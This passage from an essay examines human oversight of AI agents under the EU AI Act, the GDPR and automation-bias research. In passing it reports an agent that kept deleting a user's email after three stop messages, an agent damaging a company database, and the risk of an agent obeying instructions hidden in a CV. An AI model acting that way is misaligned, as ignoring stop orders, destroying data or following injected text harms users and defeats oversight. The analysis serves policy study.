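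*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the acne pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions, again with three stages of physician review. Acne is rarely dangerous, but a first prescription is harder to get right than a renewal. Nolla's AI can't rely, as Doctronic's can, on an earlier clinician's choice of drug or the patient's experience of taking it.

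## The European Union's rule on human oversight, and whether people can meet it

The European Union has put human oversight into a statute, whereas Utah agreed its terms for physicians' review with a single company and can change them in writing. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists what people must be able to do when they supervise a high-risk AI system. These duties do not apply yet, so no court has interpreted them, but research on automation already gives reason to doubt that people can do everything on the list.

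### What the maker and the user must arrange

The Act calls the maker of a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

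Suppose an employer uses an agent to read job applications, rank them and reject the weakest. The provider would have to enable a recruiter to do the following:

| What Article 14 lists | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the agent misreads scanned certificates, and can see when it suddenly rejects far more people |
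| Remain aware of automation bias | Remembers that a confident ranking can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or a position in the ranking |
| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | Can interview someone the agent ranked last, and withdraw a rejection |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Can halt the agent halfway through a batch and see which applicants have had an answer |

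The last two abilities are the hardest to provide in an agent. A recruiter can withdraw a rejection, but nobody can reverse a completed payment without the recipient's help, so a maker who takes Article 14 seriously has a reason to use drafts and delayed actions. A stop button also has to work in an emergency. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting after she sent it three messages to stop.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A recruiter who watches the agent and can intervene might be enough if the risk is low. Article 14 alone would probably not forbid an arrangement like Utah's third phase, in which physicians check only a sample of renewals.

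The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. But people tend to be fooled by the same lookalikes, so the real benefit is probably smaller, and it shrinks further if the second person knows what the first decided. A large exception covers uses for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

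Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. As given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace. The applicants in the example would have a right to know that the agent was helping to decide about them.

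### When an agent counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include AI agents, so an agent has to meet Article 14 if it is high-risk. The Act has no separate category for agents, and the Commission calls its thinking on them preliminary.

An agent can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs certification by an outside body, as many medical devices do. Or its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

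The agent that sorts job applications is therefore high-risk, while the agent that pays a small firm's invoices is not. An assistant sold only for sorting mail or a tool sold only for writing code would not be high-risk either. The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, but the damage to Yue's inbox and PocketOS's database depended on what the agents had access to.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything, does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, and could foresee them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not help if the advertising promotes them. An employer that uses a general-purpose agent to process job applications may also take on the provider's duties.

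Under the draft, the European Commission would also judge several linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider could not avoid the rules by dividing the reading, scoring and rejecting among three agents. Adding a person who approves the result would not avoid them either. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow and procedural, prepares for someone else's assessment, or improves work that a person has already completed. Even then, the system is not exempt if it profiles people, as an agent that scores applicants does.

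These guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force and postponed them:

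- to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III
- to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components

The legislators' stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore buy a non-compliant agent in 2028. However, makers of agents often replace the underlying models, and each time they will have to consider whether the change is significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

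### Who made the decision

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

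Because of the word "solely", a company might be tempted to have an employee sign whatever the software recommends and claim that a person made the decision.

The Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in the SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA declined to tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

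The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's protection, because the lender often couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. The judgment did not prohibit credit scores. It left the German court to determine whether national law provided a valid exception.

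Under the ruling, the machine's influence on a decision matters more than who signed it, and the same is true for agents. If a recruiter approves every rejection an agent proposes, the agent may in effect have made the decisions. But the case concerned a score that one company gives to another, and the Court did not say how much influence counts as "strongly". As with permission prompts, a high approval rate cannot show who really decided. A better test is what the recruiter does when the agent is wrong.

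The GDPR and the AI Act also give companies different incentives. Genuine human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk AI system stays high-risk however many people supervise it. Article 22 may change, since White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that legislators are still negotiating amendments to the GDPR from the same package.

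### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, but the argument carries over to agents:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is often the most difficult part.
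2. The operator has to watch for rare faults, although even motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to something that hardly ever changes.
3. Skills fade without practice. But the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than routine operation.
4. The first operators learned the work by doing it. Their successors may never have done it by hand.

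Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. This creates a difficulty for Article 14, because the recruiter has fewer chances to learn what a bad ranking looks like as the agent improves.

Recent evidence from medicine supports the third step. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compares only examinations that doctors did without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

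That is a large drop in a short time, and the doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients, or in how doctors chose which examinations to do without the software, could explain part of the drop. The study also concerned a visual skill that doctors use in seconds, and it is unknown whether a recruiter's or programmer's judgement fades as quickly.

### Whether awareness protects against automation bias

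The second ability on Article 14's list is to remain aware of automation bias. This assumes that awareness helps. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this assumption in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

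Physicians who saw unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). This difference is averaged over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points.

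The study had no untrained comparison group, so the training may still have helped. But it did not make the physicians immune, and few deployers are likely to give their overseers 20 hours of it.

Experience helps more, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to a standard category after seeing one supposedly suggested by an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

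| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists would have misjudged some of these images without any suggestion, so the bias is smaller than the gap between the columns. Comparing the rows is more useful. The three groups looked equally good when the system's suggestions were correct, and their difference in skill appeared only when it was wrong. An employer who checks overseers only on ordinary cases could easily miss that some of them cannot catch the system's mistakes.

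Both experiments also used a high share of wrong suggestions, so overseers may do worse in ordinary work.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) identify a related legal problem in *Automation bias in the AI Act*. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias also depends on the system's design and the context in which people work. A recruiter who has to process 400 applications in a morning is likely to rely on the system's ranking even if the manual warns against it. The provider does not control that workload, and the employer's duty to provide competent, trained and supported overseers does not mention automation bias.

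It is also unclear how anyone would prove compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective, whether overseers recognise automation bias, or whether they understand a system well enough. An inspector can easily check that a warning about automation bias appears on the screen, but would need an experiment to find out whether it changes anyone's decisions.

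### Green's criticism

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some prohibit decisions made by software alone, some require that officials remain free to depart from the software's advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green makes two objections to these policies.

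One problem is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They often fail to recognise bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they frequently make the result worse. In the AMIE experiment, for example, physicians' edits worsened the system's diagnoses in more scenarios than they improved.

The other, political objection is that a rule requiring oversight can protect the agency that chose a flawed system instead of the people the system affects. Officials can answer every concern about the system by pointing to the person who has the final say, and this can make the system acceptable despite its flaws. When the system causes harm, they can blame that person, who may have had neither the time nor the information to prevent it.

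Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. If the agency could not show that its staff catch the algorithm's mistakes, it could not count their presence as a safeguard.

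This would be slow, and a system that helps people might wait months for approval. The democratic step also suits a welfare office better than a private employer, but the demand for evidence suits both. An employer could be required to show, before the agent rejects anyone, that its recruiters notice when the agent rejects the wrong people. The Act does not explicitly require such evidence. Article 14 does require that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a court ruling or technical standard could establish that this includes a duty to provide the evidence.

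### How agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. Users must pursue their own goal while monitoring an agent that produces plans, tool calls and results faster than they can read them. An agent's proposal also influences people who have not yet formed their own view, an effect known as anchoring. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating a plan as a reliable account of what the agent will do.

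Over months, people also do less of the underlying work. Mitchell and colleagues sum up the effect as "oversight degrades the overseer": experts get out of practice and beginners may never become experts, though both need expertise to recognise a bad action.

They collect remedies from research on automation and add a few of their own. For the recruiter, these could include:

- Deliberate friction. The recruiter records a view of an application before seeing the agent's ranking, or has to say what evidence would change their mind before approving a rejection.
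- Interfaces that restore awareness. The agent finishes a batch and presents the related changes together, so that the recruiter can see the whole again instead of answering isolated prompts. Software checks whatever needs no judgement, such as whether a form is complete.
- Rotation and breaks. Recruiters alternate between supervising the agent and other work, and several people share long sessions.
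- Practice without the agent. Recruiters regularly assess some applications from scratch.
- Separate roles. The person who approves rejections has no target for how many to process and does not benefit from approving them.

Rotation, breaks and separate roles do not depend on overseers noticing their own fatigue. Practice without the agent addresses the loss of skill most directly, but it limits how much work the agent can save. If recruiters assess one application in ten by hand, the agent can save at most 90% of their work.

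The evidence for friction is mixed. In the study of execution plans by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, asking people a question that made them think about a plan's assumptions did not clearly improve their judgement compared with asking no question. People also tend to dislike systems that make them think harder, so a deployer may be tempted to turn the friction off. Mitchell and colleagues argue for their remedies but do not report a trial, and nobody has tested the remedies together on people who supervise agents for months.

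They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a longer plan is already under way. The difference is real, but the objection may still be partly right, because most of the evidence comes from people's first months or years with these tools.

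### What overseers are still good for

Human oversight can be worthwhile even if it misses some errors. A rejected applicant can complain to an overseer who has the authority to look at the case again. Overseers can also notice things that no one thought to measure, as members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards did when they raised concerns about particular drugs.

The argument from accountability is limited, however, because an organisation can be held accountable without a human overseer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence and held the authority responsible for choosing the system and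 using its output. If an employer is liable for its agent's rejections whether or not a recruiter reviews them, the review is justified only if it improves the decisions.

The employer could measure how often the recruiter catches the agent's errors by planting some in their queue, as Doctronic could with its physicians. If a recruiter catches 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be 56–94%. If the recruiter catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. The same test would help with the question in SCHUFA, because a recruiter who passes on nearly every planted error is drawing very strongly on the agent, whatever their job description.

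Frequent errors probably keep people alert, so if an employer tests recruiters for one week and then stops, they will likely catch a smaller share of errors afterwards than they did in the test. If the employer keeps testing, the tests should help keep recruiters alert.

The Act may discourage such tests. Reed and colleagues note that thorough monitoring produces evidence that investigators can later use against an organisation, while an organisation that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. Under Article 26, an employer that discovers a risk must report it and suspend the system, so an employer that wants to keep the agent running has a reason not to look for risks. Regulators could counter this by requiring the tests.

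### Limiting what the agent can do

Reed and colleagues doubt that human oversight can be relied on so heavily. A user sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means, and its explanations of its choices are unreliable. A reviewer who can't see why an agent acted, or who intervenes too late to change the result, oversees the agent without controlling it. The organisation that uses the agent may not know its weaknesses either, because that knowledge is scattered among the companies that trained the model, adapted it and connected it to other services.

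They conclude that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough. The organisation must also technically restrict what the agent can do, so that it cannot make decisions beyond the limits its user expected. They derive this mainly from data protection law, which requires organisations to build protection into a system from the start.

Their legal argument is weaker than their practical one. One of the two enforcement cases they cite, a German fine against the clothing company H&M, concerned notes managers kept about employees' illnesses and private lives, not an agent that exceeded its limits. Article 14 allows a provider to build in technical measures, but the article's purpose is to help people oversee the system. It does not clearly require anyone to remove a tool that an agent doesn't need.

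Such a restriction would be simple for the employer. The agent could read applications, rank them and draft rejections, but would have no tool for sending the rejections. A tired recruiter might still send a rejection that the agent should not have written. But an agent that misread an instruction, or obeyed one hidden in an applicant's CV, could not reject 400 people on its own.
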